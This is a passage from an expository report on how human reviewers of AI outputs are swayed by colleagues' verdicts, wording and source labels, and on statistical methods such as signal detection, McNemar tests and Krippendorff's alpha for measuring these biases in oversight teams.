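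In Experiment 3, 336 people worked on the same task, and most could request a peer's opinion. Across everyone who had this option, over-reliance again fell and under-reliance rose. Participants who made at least one request and whose peers usually agreed with the AI showed less over-reliance than similar people in the control group, without more under-reliance. But people who ask for a second opinion may differ from those who don't in ways that this comparison missed, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups assigned at random.

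### Groups that share an AI adviser

Discussion with colleagues might expose an AI's mistakes, because one person can notice what another has missed. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared individuals with groups in an experiment with 326 crowd-workers. Participants read profiles of real criminal defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial tool that several American states have used. Some participants decided alone, while others discussed each case in an online chatroom until they agreed.

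Groups followed COMPAS more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, but their accuracy was not significantly different. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned one of its wrong predictions. They also seemed fairer by one criterion, equal accuracy across different groups of defendants. Groups whose members had more varied ways of thinking followed COMPAS less, but this did not make them more accurate or fairer.

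The chat records suggest that some people used the tool's prediction as a starting point for their own, and that groups that couldn't agree sometimes used it to decide. When both happened, the prediction counted twice, once when members formed their opinions and again when the group decided.

Groups could follow an AI more often than individuals do, even without using it as a tiebreaker. If each of three people has an independent 70% chance of agreeing with the AI, the majority will agree with it about 78% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer most people already favour. A majority vote therefore makes mistakes more common when most people would accept the AI's wrong advice, and less common when most would reject it.

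*Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child-protection teams used an algorithm, and suggests that deciding together may have contributed to the algorithm's success. The study couldn't directly compare teams with people working alone, so it compared days with larger and smaller teams. Even if larger teams benefited more, that wouldn't show whether members had copied one another. Matching overrides in hospital, content-moderation and bank records don't show copying either. A researcher would also need to know which colleagues' decisions each reviewer had already seen.

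### What colleagues normally do with AI

Even without seeing colleagues' verdicts on an output, a reviewer may notice that everyone in the office uses an AI tool, or that nobody does, and follow that norm. Bogard and Shu (2022), in *Algorithm aversion and the aversion to counter-normative decision procedures*, tested whether algorithm aversion comes partly from a dislike of departing from normal practice. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, report that in Bogard and Shu's experiments the aversion reversed when using an algorithm was the norm. These experiments included medical decisions and sports predictions with money at stake.

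Kornowicz and colleagues tested a similar idea in an office setting. They asked 245 people in the UK to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm who has to write a market analysis. The employee sees that the boss, or in other versions the coworkers, usually consult either an AI tool or a senior analyst. The employee then chooses one of the two, and the client is disappointed with the report. Participants rated how much they would regret the choice, from 1 to 5. The table combines the boss and coworker versions.

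| The employee's choice | Average regret when others use the analyst | Average regret when others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Senior analyst | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Choosing the AI led to more regret than choosing the analyst, whatever other people did. Regret was about 0.4 points lower when the AI was the usual choice, but the aversion to the AI did not reverse, as it had in Bogard and Shu's work. Kornowicz and colleagues suggest that the stakes in the earlier experiments or their way of measuring regret may explain the difference.

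In the main analysis, going against the norm increased regret by 0.25 points on average. Based on the averages in the table, almost all of this increase came from people who used AI when others didn't. People who asked the analyst in an office that normally used AI felt hardly any more regret than those who asked the analyst where that was usual. On this evidence, a norm of using AI reduces regret among people who relied on AI and got a bad result, but does little to increase regret among those who consulted a person instead.

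Whether the norm came from colleagues or the boss made no significant difference (p = .106). The estimate was slightly higher for the boss, at 0.16 points. Each version of the story had only 22 to 36 participants, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Kornowicz and colleagues conclude that a wish to avoid regret is a central reason for imitation, but their participants read about a choice and imagined how they would feel after it had failed, rather than choosing whether to imitate anyone. When people make a real decision, they might not think about regret, or might accept some regret to get a better result. The choice in the story was also about where to get help, and consulting the colleague everyone else consults is easier to defend than finding a mistake in an AI's report and approving it because everyone else does.

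### Do people treat the AI itself as a peer?

Liel and Zalmanson ran four studies in which 1,445 crowd-workers labelled easy images with the help of an AI. Participants sometimes adopted the AI's labels even when they could see that the labels were wrong, partly because they felt uncomfortable disagreeing. This resembles the conformity in Deutsch and Gerard's line experiment.

People may feel uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI even if they don't care about its opinion of them. Crowd-workers often depend on an employer they never meet, who may refuse to pay for work that looks wrong. They may worry that the employer trusts the AI's labels, or that they have misunderstood the task. An employer could test whether fear about pay is the cause by promising to pay for every answer, whether or not it matched the AI's. If people still gave in to the AI as often, fear about pay would be a poor explanation.

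*More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment on whether several AIs can create the same kind of pressure as a group of people. In the main study, 260 Japanese-speaking crowd-workers made 50 predictions about people's income, criminal reoffending or interest in a second date. They gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for the participants' first answers.

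When participants initially disagreed with the majority's answer, the number of AIs had no significant effect on how often they switched to it, but how much the AIs agreed with each other had a large effect. These are the switching rates for panels of five.

| Prediction | All five AIs agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
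| Second date | 65% | 42% | 28% |

A single dissenting AI significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks. The drop in the income task was smaller and not significant.

People have good reason to take unanimous advice seriously. If five AIs each have a 70% chance of being right and make independent errors, the majority answer is right almost 99% of the time when all five agree and about 93% of the time when one dissents. Under these assumptions, someone who is right 64% of the time should switch to the majority's answer even when the panel splits three to two, although the majority would be right in only about 57% of those disagreements. The AIs in the experiment had learned from the same data, so their errors overlapped and their agreement was weaker evidence than these figures imply. Still, participants seemed to undertrust divided panels at least as much as they overtrusted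 unanimous ones.

When a panel of three AIs unanimously gave the wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one gave it up 79% of the time in the income task, 58% in the reoffending task and 68% in the dating task. When only two of the three AIs were wrong, these figures were 40%, 25% and 35%. The researchers did not choose which cases would divide the AIs, so some of the gap may come from differences between the cases. For example, the people all three AIs misjudged may have had profiles that misled humans too.

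There is little evidence that social pressure caused the switching. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated the pressure they felt from the AIs at 1.1 to 1.6 on average. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size. Some participants did write that they felt they had to go along with a majority, while others described counting votes. In a further study with 88 people, giving three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone had no significant effect on switching or accuracy.

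Most of these participants probably treated the AIs' agreement as evidence. A minority may have felt something closer to peer pressure. Changing an AI's appearance would do little for the first group, who need to know whether the AIs' errors are independent. An organisation that shows a reviewer matching answers from three copies of the same model would create an impression of agreement without adding much evidence.

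### From strangers to named colleagues

Very few studies resemble the case where Tom checks an AI-written summary and sees that his colleague Maya has already approved it. None of the experiments described here showed someone reviewing an AI's output the verdict of a colleague they knew by name. Lu and colleagues came closest, but the peers in their study were anonymous strangers who had judged the film reviews without seeing the AI's answer. Maya, by contrast, saw the AI's summary before giving her verdict. If it misled her, her approval adds little evidence that the summary is right, and Tom may mistake it for a separate check.

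Knowing Maya could make Tom more or less likely to follow her. He may respect her experience, expect to work with her again or dislike contradicting her in a shared record. Being on the same team may also add to her influence, as it did among Deutsch and Gerard's students. But Tom may know that Maya rushes through summaries on Friday afternoons, which would be a good reason to ignore her approval. The medical reviewers knew only their supposed colleagues' field, so they could not adjust for habits like this.

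It is reasonable to expect that showing reviewers a colleague's verdict will change some of theirs, even if nobody puts pressure on them. This happened among medical experts who had already scored the work themselves, and it probably doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine produced that work. Recording an independent first judgement preserves what each reviewer thought, but it doesn't stop them changing their minds afterwards. (Blind double reading, in which two people judge separately, prevents this at least until both have finished.)

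The size of the effect is much harder to carry over. Medical experts changed their score in 47% of reviews after several supposed colleagues had all disagreed in the same direction, and a change could be as small as one point out of eight. Changing "reject" to "pass" is a bigger concession than moving a proposal from 5 to 4, because it reverses the decision. A reviewer who can point to a missing bleeding episode also has firmer grounds for keeping their verdict than someone judging whether a research idea is promising.

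## How framing effects and imitation are measured

An organisation can't learn from other people's experiments how strongly wording or a colleague's verdict affects its own reviewers, so it has to test them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether oversight meets the requirements of the EU's AI Act. A checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training on automation bias and have a stop button. In an empirical test, reviewers work for a set time while testers record whether they catch faulty outputs and override them correctly. Only the empirical test measures whether review works, but it costs more and needs people who can run experiments.

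### Random frames and known answers

To test whether its reviewers respond differently to "This tool is correct 95% of the time" and "This tool is wrong 5% of the time", a hospital should randomly assign each reviewer to see one of the two sentences. If it instead changed the wording for everyone in March and compared March with February, a new software version or a busier month could explain any difference.

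Both framings must appear with the same outputs. If one came with harder outputs, the effect of that difficulty could be mistaken for a framing effect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, people switched to an AI's guess more often when a transcript seemed difficult and when they had little confidence in their own guess.

The hospital also needs outputs with known answers, because fewer rejections could mean fewer needless rejections or more missed faults. Experts can check a set of summaries thoroughly, leave some as they are and plant one mistake in each of the others. Someone has to remove the planted mistakes after the reviewer's verdict so that no doctor treats a patient based on one.

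### Separating the ability to see faults from the willingness to reject

Signal detection theory provides measures of both framing effects and imitation. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, and that the reviewer rejects the output when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Faulty outputs give more evidence on average, but some sound outputs give more than some faulty ones.

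Let H be the share of faulty outputs that reviewers reject (the hit rate) and FA the share of sound outputs that they reject (the false-alarm rate). *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas for sensitivity, written d′, and the criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence from faulty outputs and from sound ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold for rejecting an output from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that reviewers are reluctant to reject.

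Here is an invented result for two frames.

| | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Frame B | 60% | 8% | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 | 0.58 |

Reviewers missed twice as many faults under frame B because they were less willing to reject outputs. Their sensitivity, or ability to recognise faults, was almost the same. If they had missed as many faults but still rejected 20% of sound outputs, sensitivity would have fallen to 1.09, which would have indicated that the frame made faults harder to recognise.

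Accuracy alone would not reveal this, because which frame looks better can depend on the share of outputs that are faulty. If half are faulty, reviewers are right 80% of the time under frame A and 76% under frame B. If a tenth are faulty, they are right 80% of the time under frame A and 89% under frame B.

Sensitivity may have changed even if its two estimates are nearly equal. With 300 independent verdicts on faulty outputs and 300 on sound ones under each frame, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.17 for the change in criterion and ±0.34 for the change in sensitivity. The criterion shift of 0.58 would be clear, but sensitivity could still have fallen to about 1.3. At that level, a reviewer with a neutral criterion would catch 75% of faults instead of 80% and wrongly reject 25% of sound outputs instead of 20%.

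The hospital should calculate these measures for each reviewer before averaging. Suppose two reviewers both have a sensitivity of 1.68, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1. If the hospital pools their verdicts, the hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate 30%, which gives a sensitivity of only 1.06. A frame that made some reviewers stricter and others more lenient could therefore seem to reduce their ability.

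When each person reviews only a few outputs, some will catch every fault, and z(100%) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty outputs, and does the same for false alarms and sound outputs. A reviewer who makes no mistakes on 10 faulty and 10 sound outputs gets a sensitivity of 3.38. With 20 of each, the same record gives 3.96. Because the corrected score depends on the number of outputs, reviewers should judge equal numbers under both frames.

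*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on five large language models that reviewed another AI's restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and one that broke a single requirement, and the evidence of the violation was always visible. The researchers varied how detailed an account the models saw of the AI's checking, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the restaurant it described. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors on average, however detailed the account was. But the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the account became more detailed. Labelling the evidence greatly reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

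Chen and colleagues interpret the extra rejections as a shift in the criterion. This is hard to confirm when hit rates are so close to 100%, because a pure shift of this size would raise a hit rate of 99.3% to above 99.99%, a difference too small to detect with 19 tasks. A loss of sensitivity could produce the same results. Distinguishing the two requires a test with some errors that reviewers miss. The experiment tested models, so it provides no direct evidence about people, but one of its checks would work well with them. The researchers recorded whether a model that rejected a faulty recommendation named the actual violation, which it did in 98% of cases. Without this check, a reviewer who rejected an output for the wrong reason would be counted as having found the fault.

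Having reviewers name the fault also helps separate noticing a problem from being able and willing to intervene, a distinction Gaube and colleagues make. If reviewers mark suspected faults before giving a verdict, the hospital can see whether a frame made them notice fewer faults or made them pass outputs they had already marked.

### Comparing people or comparing the same person twice

In the simplest design, each reviewer sees one of two framings, and researchers compare the two groups. Reviewers can't notice a change in wording because they see only one version, but differences between reviewers add noise. A group that happens to include several strict reviewers will reject more outputs under either wording.

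If each reviewer works under both frames, differences in general strictness largely cancel out of the comparison. One group can judge set 1 of the outputs under frame A and set 2 under frame B, while a second group judges set 1 under B and set 2 under A, so that each output appears equally often under each frame. The remaining risk is carry-over, in which the first frame affects verdicts given under the second. Someone who has read "wrong 5% of the time" may still remember it when later shown "correct 95% of the time". A random half of the reviewers should start with each frame, and the hospital can check whether the effect is the same in the first period, before anyone has seen the other wording.

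Reviewers can also judge the same output twice, some weeks apart. This gives the closest comparison, but people who remember their first verdict may repeat it and hide a real effect. The McNemar test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the verdict changed:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of outputs rejected only under frame A, and b is the number rejected only under frame B. A result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below .05.

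Suppose 200 reviewers each judge one faulty summary twice, once under frame A and once under frame B. Of these, 100 reject it both times, 40 pass it both times, 42 reject it only under frame A, and 18 reject it only under frame B. Then χ² is (42 − 18)² / 60 = 9.6, and p is about .002. The imbalance of 42 to 18 is evidence of framing, provided that a random half of the reviewers saw frame B first, because ordinary inconsistency should produce about as many changes in each direction. The total of 60 changed verdicts is not evidence by itself, since people contradict themselves about as often when the wording stays the same.

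### How far people move towards advice

When an AI or a colleague gives advice, the experimenter can ask for an independent first judgement and measure what happens next. For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A reviewer who estimates a repair at 100, sees an AI's estimate of 140 and settles on 120 has a weight of advice of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the reviewer ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

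The measure can give extreme values when the first answer is close to the advice. If a reviewer first answered 100, the AI said 101, and the reviewer settled on 103, the weight would be 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) excludes gaps of less than five units and limits all weights to between 0 and 1. This removes absurd values, but it also hides people who move away from the advice or past it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) allows weights from −5 to 5, to include people who became more confident than the advice.

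An average weight of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or that 40% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. The 2021 study therefore separately reports how many people changed their answer by more than a set amount and how far those people moved. The difference matters to an organisation because a clearer explanation of the advice might help people who ignored it but not people who had already weighed it.

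For yes-or-no answers, researchers count harmful switches (from right to wrong) and helpful ones (from wrong to right). To do this, they need to know the correct answer and each person's first judgement. Both counts can rise together, as they did when an AI gave its advice more warmly.

Measured over-reliance depends on which cases are included. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) includes only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, and defines over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations in those cases that people switched to. Suppose an AI gives 100 people a wrong answer. Sixty had already chosen that answer, and ten of the other 40 switch to it. Over-reliance is 25% by this definition, but 70% of people end up accepting the wrong answer. The 25% is a better measure of the AI's influence than the 70%, but a worse measure of how much harm may follow.

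### Why an override rate doesn't identify a bias

Organisations often have a simpler measure, the share of outputs that reviewers override. If an AI system produces 100 outputs, 20 of them faulty, and three reviewers each reject 20, each reviewer has an override rate of 20%, whether or not the rejected outputs are the faulty ones.

| Reviewer | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Total errors |
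|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Carl | 4 | 16 | 32 |

All three reviewers override 20% of outputs and agree with the AI on 80%, but Ana finds every fault, while Carl does no better than chance. Neither the override rate nor the agreement rate shows whether a reviewer relies too much or too little on the AI.

A change in the rejection rate is also ambiguous, because it can come from the outputs as well as from the reviewers. Reviewers who reject 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones will reject 44% of all outputs if 40% are faulty. If the AI improves and only 10% are faulty, the same reviewers will reject 26%. Someone who saw only the rejection rate might conclude that they had become complacent, although they judge exactly as before.

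In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged used-car prices and overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so random overriding would have rejected correct advice three times as often as wrong advice. Participants rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, a sensitivity of about 0.3, which indicates only a slight ability to recognise bad advice.

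Agreement with an AI is also ambiguous because people might have reached the same answer without it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty of them used a procedure with more than one step, such as asking people to decide before and after seeing the advice. But asking for a first judgement may make people think harder than they normally would, so the results may understate how much a hurried reviewer relies on the AI. Twenty of the 22 studies used participants without relevant expertise, which is another reason for organisations to test their own staff.

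### Testing whether reviewers imitate one another

To find out whether Tom imitates Maya, the hospital can hide her verdicts from him on a random half of the outputs and compare how often the two agree on each half. Suppose they agree on 70% of the outputs when her verdicts are hidden and 82% when he can see them. If he hadn't seen her verdicts, they would have disagreed on about 30% of the second group too, instead of 18%. Tom therefore adopted Maya's verdict in about 40% of the cases where he would otherwise have differed. Shared training or a shared AI tool can't explain the gap, because both affect the two halves equally.

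Reviewers must have no way of learning a colleague's verdict on the blind outputs. If only summaries that Maya has passed reach Tom's queue, he knows her verdict without seeing it. Colleagues who sit together may also reveal their verdicts when they discuss difficult cases.

Randomising which verdict Tom sees is a more direct test. Researchers have done this with invented scores, but a hospital can avoid deceiving its staff by using outputs on which two earlier reviewers disagreed. The computer randomly shows Tom one of the two verdicts. If he rejects 58% of outputs after seeing a rejection, 35% after seeing a pass and 45% after seeing neither, both verdicts influence him. The effect would probably be smaller on clear outputs than on these contested ones. Adding seeded errors that one of the earlier reviewers missed would show whether the influence makes Tom less accurate.

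The hospital should also vary who goes first. Suppose Maya rejects 40% of outputs when she works blind and Tom rejects 20%. If going second raises Tom's rate to 30% but leaves Maya's at 40%, only Tom is imitating the other reviewer. Varying the order is not enough if reviewers can read one another's verdicts whoever goes first, as they could in the ICML trial.

### Why ordinary review logs are inconclusive

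Researchers usually can't identify imitation from existing records, for reasons the economist Charles Manski explained in 1993. People in the same group may behave alike because they influence one another, because their colleagues' characteristics affect them, or because they share similar backgrounds and conditions. Manski called the difficulty of telling these apart the reflection problem, comparing it to watching a person and a mirror image move together without knowing which causes the other's movement.

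A simple model shows the problem. Let y be a reviewer's rejection rate in percentage points and x their hours of training. X and Y are the team's averages of the same quantities:

y = constant + p × x + q × X + m × Y

The number p is the effect of a reviewer's own training, q is the effect of having well-trained colleagues, and m is imitation of the team's verdicts. But Y itself depends on X, because the team's rejection rate is the average of its members' rates. Substituting for Y leaves

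y = new constant + p × x + [(q + m × p) / (1 − m)] × X

Suppose the logs show that p and the number in square brackets are both 0.5. This result fits a team that imitates strongly (m = 0.5, q = 0) and, equally well, a team in which nobody imitates anyone but well-trained colleagues explain the rules to the others (m = 0, q = 0.5). More records of the same kind would not distinguish between the two explanations.

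Timestamps help only a little. If Maya always goes first, Tom can't have influenced her verdict, but they may still agree because both respond to the same features of the output. An 82% agreement rate, for example, could arise if they judge independently and are each right 90% of the time, or if each is right 80% of the time and Tom copies Maya in about 44% of cases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge a similar limit in their plan for detecting stress among graders, since observing a drift in preferences doesn't show what caused it.

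Logs can be more informative when part of the review process is already random. If a hospital's software assigns outputs to second reviewers at random and a fault sometimes hides the earlier verdict, the hospital has something close to an experiment.

### How imitation inflates agreement statistics

Many projects treat agreement among reviewers as a sign of quality. Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure that allows for agreement by chance:

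α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A common rule treats values of at least 0.8 as reliable and values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

Suppose half of all outputs are faulty, and Maya and Tom are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on 32% of outputs, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so alpha is 0.36. Now suppose Tom copies Maya's verdict on a random half of the outputs.

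| | Tom works independently | Tom copies half the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Disagreement | 32% | 16% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Faulty outputs that both pass | 4% | 12% |

Alpha rises from a poor value to one high enough for tentative conclusions, although neither reviewer has become more accurate and three times as many faulty outputs get past both of them. An organisation that rewarded its teams for a high alpha would encourage copying.

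Alpha is therefore only meaningful for verdicts that reviewers gave before seeing anyone else's. Even then, it can't detect a bias that the reviewers share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about graders whose working conditions push their preferences in the same direction. A frame that every grader sees would have the same effect, and could raise agreement.

### The limits of seeded errors

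Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. A tester who changes "left" to "right" creates a clear contradiction, while an AI system may leave out something that nobody thinks to look for. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors and find 40 real errors in a month. If they also catch 80% of real errors, there were about 50 and they missed ten. If they catch only 40% of real errors, there were 100 and they missed 60. Planting copies of past errors is more realistic, but somebody eventually noticed those errors, so the hardest ones to find will still be missing from the test.

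Seeded errors are usually also more common than real ones, and this can change how reviewers behave. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best criterion depends on how common faults are and on the costs of each mistake. If both mistakes are equally costly and a share f of outputs is faulty, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

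c = ln[(1 − f) / f] / d′

If a reviewer's sensitivity is 1.68, the best criterion is 0 when half the outputs are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of faults. When 5% are faulty, the best criterion rises to 1.75, and the same reviewer catches only 18%. Real reviewers probably adjust their criterion less than this, and they should reject more readily if missed faults do much more harm than needless rejections. Still, a test in which half the outputs are faulty could greatly overstate how many faults the team catches in normal work. This is less of a problem when comparing two frames, because both groups see the same mix of outputs, but the size of the framing effect may also depend on how common faults are.

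Reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully and be less influenced by the wording or by a colleague's verdict. A hospital can tell staff that it mixes test cases into their ordinary work without saying when. This is fairer than testing them secretly, and if the tests continue for months, people are less likely to change their behaviour for each one. But reviewers who suspect that any output could be a test may stay more alert than they would without the programme, so its results apply to a team that expects to be tested.

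Some review tasks have no correct answers, so errors can't be counted. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that fairness has several definitions that can't all be satisfied at once, so testers may not agree on which outputs are faulty. When graders choose between a blunt response and a gentle one, randomly assigning them to different frames can still show that a frame changes their preferences, but sensitivity is undefined without correct answers.

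### How many verdicts a test needs

Small teams can easily miss an important effect. For two independent groups, the approximate number of verdicts on faulty outputs needed under each frame is

n = 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

where h₁ and h₂ are the shares of faults caught under the two frames. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 80% to 70%, a test needs about 290 verdicts per frame, and a fall from 60% to 50% needs about 385. A reasonable plan is therefore 300 to 400 verdicts on faulty outputs per frame, and a similar number on sound ones to measure the criterion.

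These numbers hold only if every verdict is independent, but a strict reviewer tends to be strict throughout. If each reviewer judges 20 seeded errors and verdicts from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the number of verdicts needed for each frame rises by a factor of 2.9, from 290 to about 840. That requires 43 reviewers for each frame, or 86 in total, which is more than most hospital departments have reviewing AI outputs.

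The test needs fewer verdicts if reviewers judge each output under both frames. If 30% of verdicts change between frames, about 230 pairs are enough to detect a ten-point difference, provided the pairs are roughly independent. Twelve reviewers could produce that many by each judging 20 faulty outputs twice. But if the test kept to a realistic fault rate of 5%, each reviewer would have to judge 400 outputs under each frame, which would take about 67 hours at five minutes per output. A small organisation can spread the work over several months, pool its results with similar organisations, or accept that it can detect only larger effects.

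## Changing what a single reviewer is shown and asked

An organisation that has measured a bias can try to reduce it by changing what each reviewer sees and is asked. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments. The evidence for others is indirect, and the argument for them is that they remove the apparent cause of a bias.

### Giving the accuracy and the error rate together

A hospital can write "Out of 100 outputs, about 80 are correct and 20 are wrong" instead of choosing between "80% correct" and "20% wrong". This should reduce attribute framing, because every reviewer gets both figures. It may also prevent people from confusing the two percentages, as some of Vicente and Matute's participants may have done.

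This benefit is an inference, because Vicente and Matute compared each figure with the other and with no figure, but not with both together. Kühberger and DeKay disagree about whether complete descriptions remove framing effects. Even a complete sentence has to put one figure first, so a hospital could randomise the order to keep any remaining effect from pushing all its reviewers in the same direction.

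The extra words take almost no effort, but the gain is probably small because the two wordings produced similar results. Reviewers would learn more from counts for the kind of output in front of them, such as "Out of 100 scans that this tool flags, about 70 show bleeding."

### Withholding the source label

If a reviewer handles work by both people and AI, the screen can leave out who produced each item. Graders who compare "Report 1" with "Report 2" already work this way. Without a label, reviewers can't treat identical work differently because of its source, as the Greek teachers did with harsh marks. Hiding the source would have removed that small difference, but perhaps not the much larger error they made under both labels.

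Hiding the label removes useful information. In the earlier example, a report with an odd sentence had a 43% chance of being faulty if the AI wrote it and 14% if a colleague did. If half of all reports come from each source, a reviewer who can't see the label should put the chance at 30% for both. A reviewer who rejects reports when the chance of a fault is above some threshold between 14% and 43% would then make some worse decisions than with the label.

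A compromise is to have reviewers record a verdict without the source label, then show them the label and let them revise the verdict. The organisation can also compare the two verdicts to see how much the label matters. This doesn't work when reviewers know that everything in their queue comes from an AI, and disclosure rules may limit it elsewhere.

### Asking for reasons on both sides

Asking reviewers "Why should we accept this output?" draws their attention to its strengths, while asking "Why should we reject it?" draws their attention to its faults. Asking both questions should reduce this effect as well as confirmation bias, because reviewers have to look for evidence against their first impression. However, writing two reasons takes longer, and hurried reviewers may resort to stock phrases.

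The nearest direct test is the first study by Recchia and colleagues, in which 192 people answered hard questions with the help of a chatbot. Half of them first read two AI-written arguments, one for each possible answer, before they questioned the chatbot. Participants did not have to produce reasons themselves. Everyone answered four questions, and the AI's own answer was right for three of them.

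| | Arguments for both answers | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the AI's answer, starting from 50% confidence | to 74% | to 83% |
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |

People who had read both arguments moved significantly less towards the AI's answer. They were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong (p < .001), and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. However, the planned tests showed no significant benefit for overall accuracy, and the comparison limited to the AI's mistakes was not planned.

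Another complication is that the chatbot didn't always repeat the mistake. Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong beforehand. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no mistake to catch. In 40 others, participants got the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both.

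However, participants who read the arguments gave probabilities that matched the results less well. The AI was right 75% of the time, so people who trusted it confidently did well on this measure, while those who had read a case for the other side had more doubts about its correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

The same study tested a financial incentive. Half the participants learned that they could earn £6 if an AI became more accurate by imitating their questioning. The incentive made no significant difference to their answers. The reward was indirect, though, and a bonus for each correct answer might have had more effect.

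### Written guidance for checking an answer

Reviewers could also receive a list of points to check, which should help them find mistakes instead of only looking for support for what they have just read. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their second study, where freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions that GPT-4 had answered. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written about its own answer, ranked by priority. For a translation into Lojban, for instance, the list included looking up the exact meaning of the two words that differed between the options.

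The guidance did not help. The group with the lists answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 74% for the group without them (p = .19). In the first of two recruitment waves, the group with the lists did significantly worse (72% against 74%). In the second, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and no longer had to use the full 20 minutes once they were sure, and the two groups scored about the same (75% with the lists and 74% without).

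The group with guidance moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the other group when the answer was right, but just as much when it was wrong, so the lists only made people doubt correct answers.

Poor guidance may explain part of this failure. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert, and time spent on the others was wasted. The result is therefore evidence against AI-written lists of this quality, but not against checklists written by people who know where a tool tends to fail.

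Ten other people answered the same questions with web search but no AI. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as both main groups. Their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so this average is imprecise, but there is no sign that seeing a mostly correct answer helped people do better than web search alone.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), had a more encouraging result. People who questioned a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people succeeded by answering what they already knew and accepting the chatbot's answer to everything else. People may also have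 exchanged more messages about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the benefit came from knowledge the AI lacked and will shrink as AI systems learn more.

### Written rationales beside a recommendation

Many systems explain their recommendations so that reviewers can spot bad ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a real competition, where 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals. Evaluators worked without AI help, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with both the recommendation and a written rationale.

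Lane and colleagues report that evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to reach the verdict the AI recommended than evaluators who judged the same proposals without seeing the recommendations. Verdicts that would have matched the AI's anyway can't explain this gap, so the recommendations did influence evaluators. The comparison doesn't show whether the verdicts improved.

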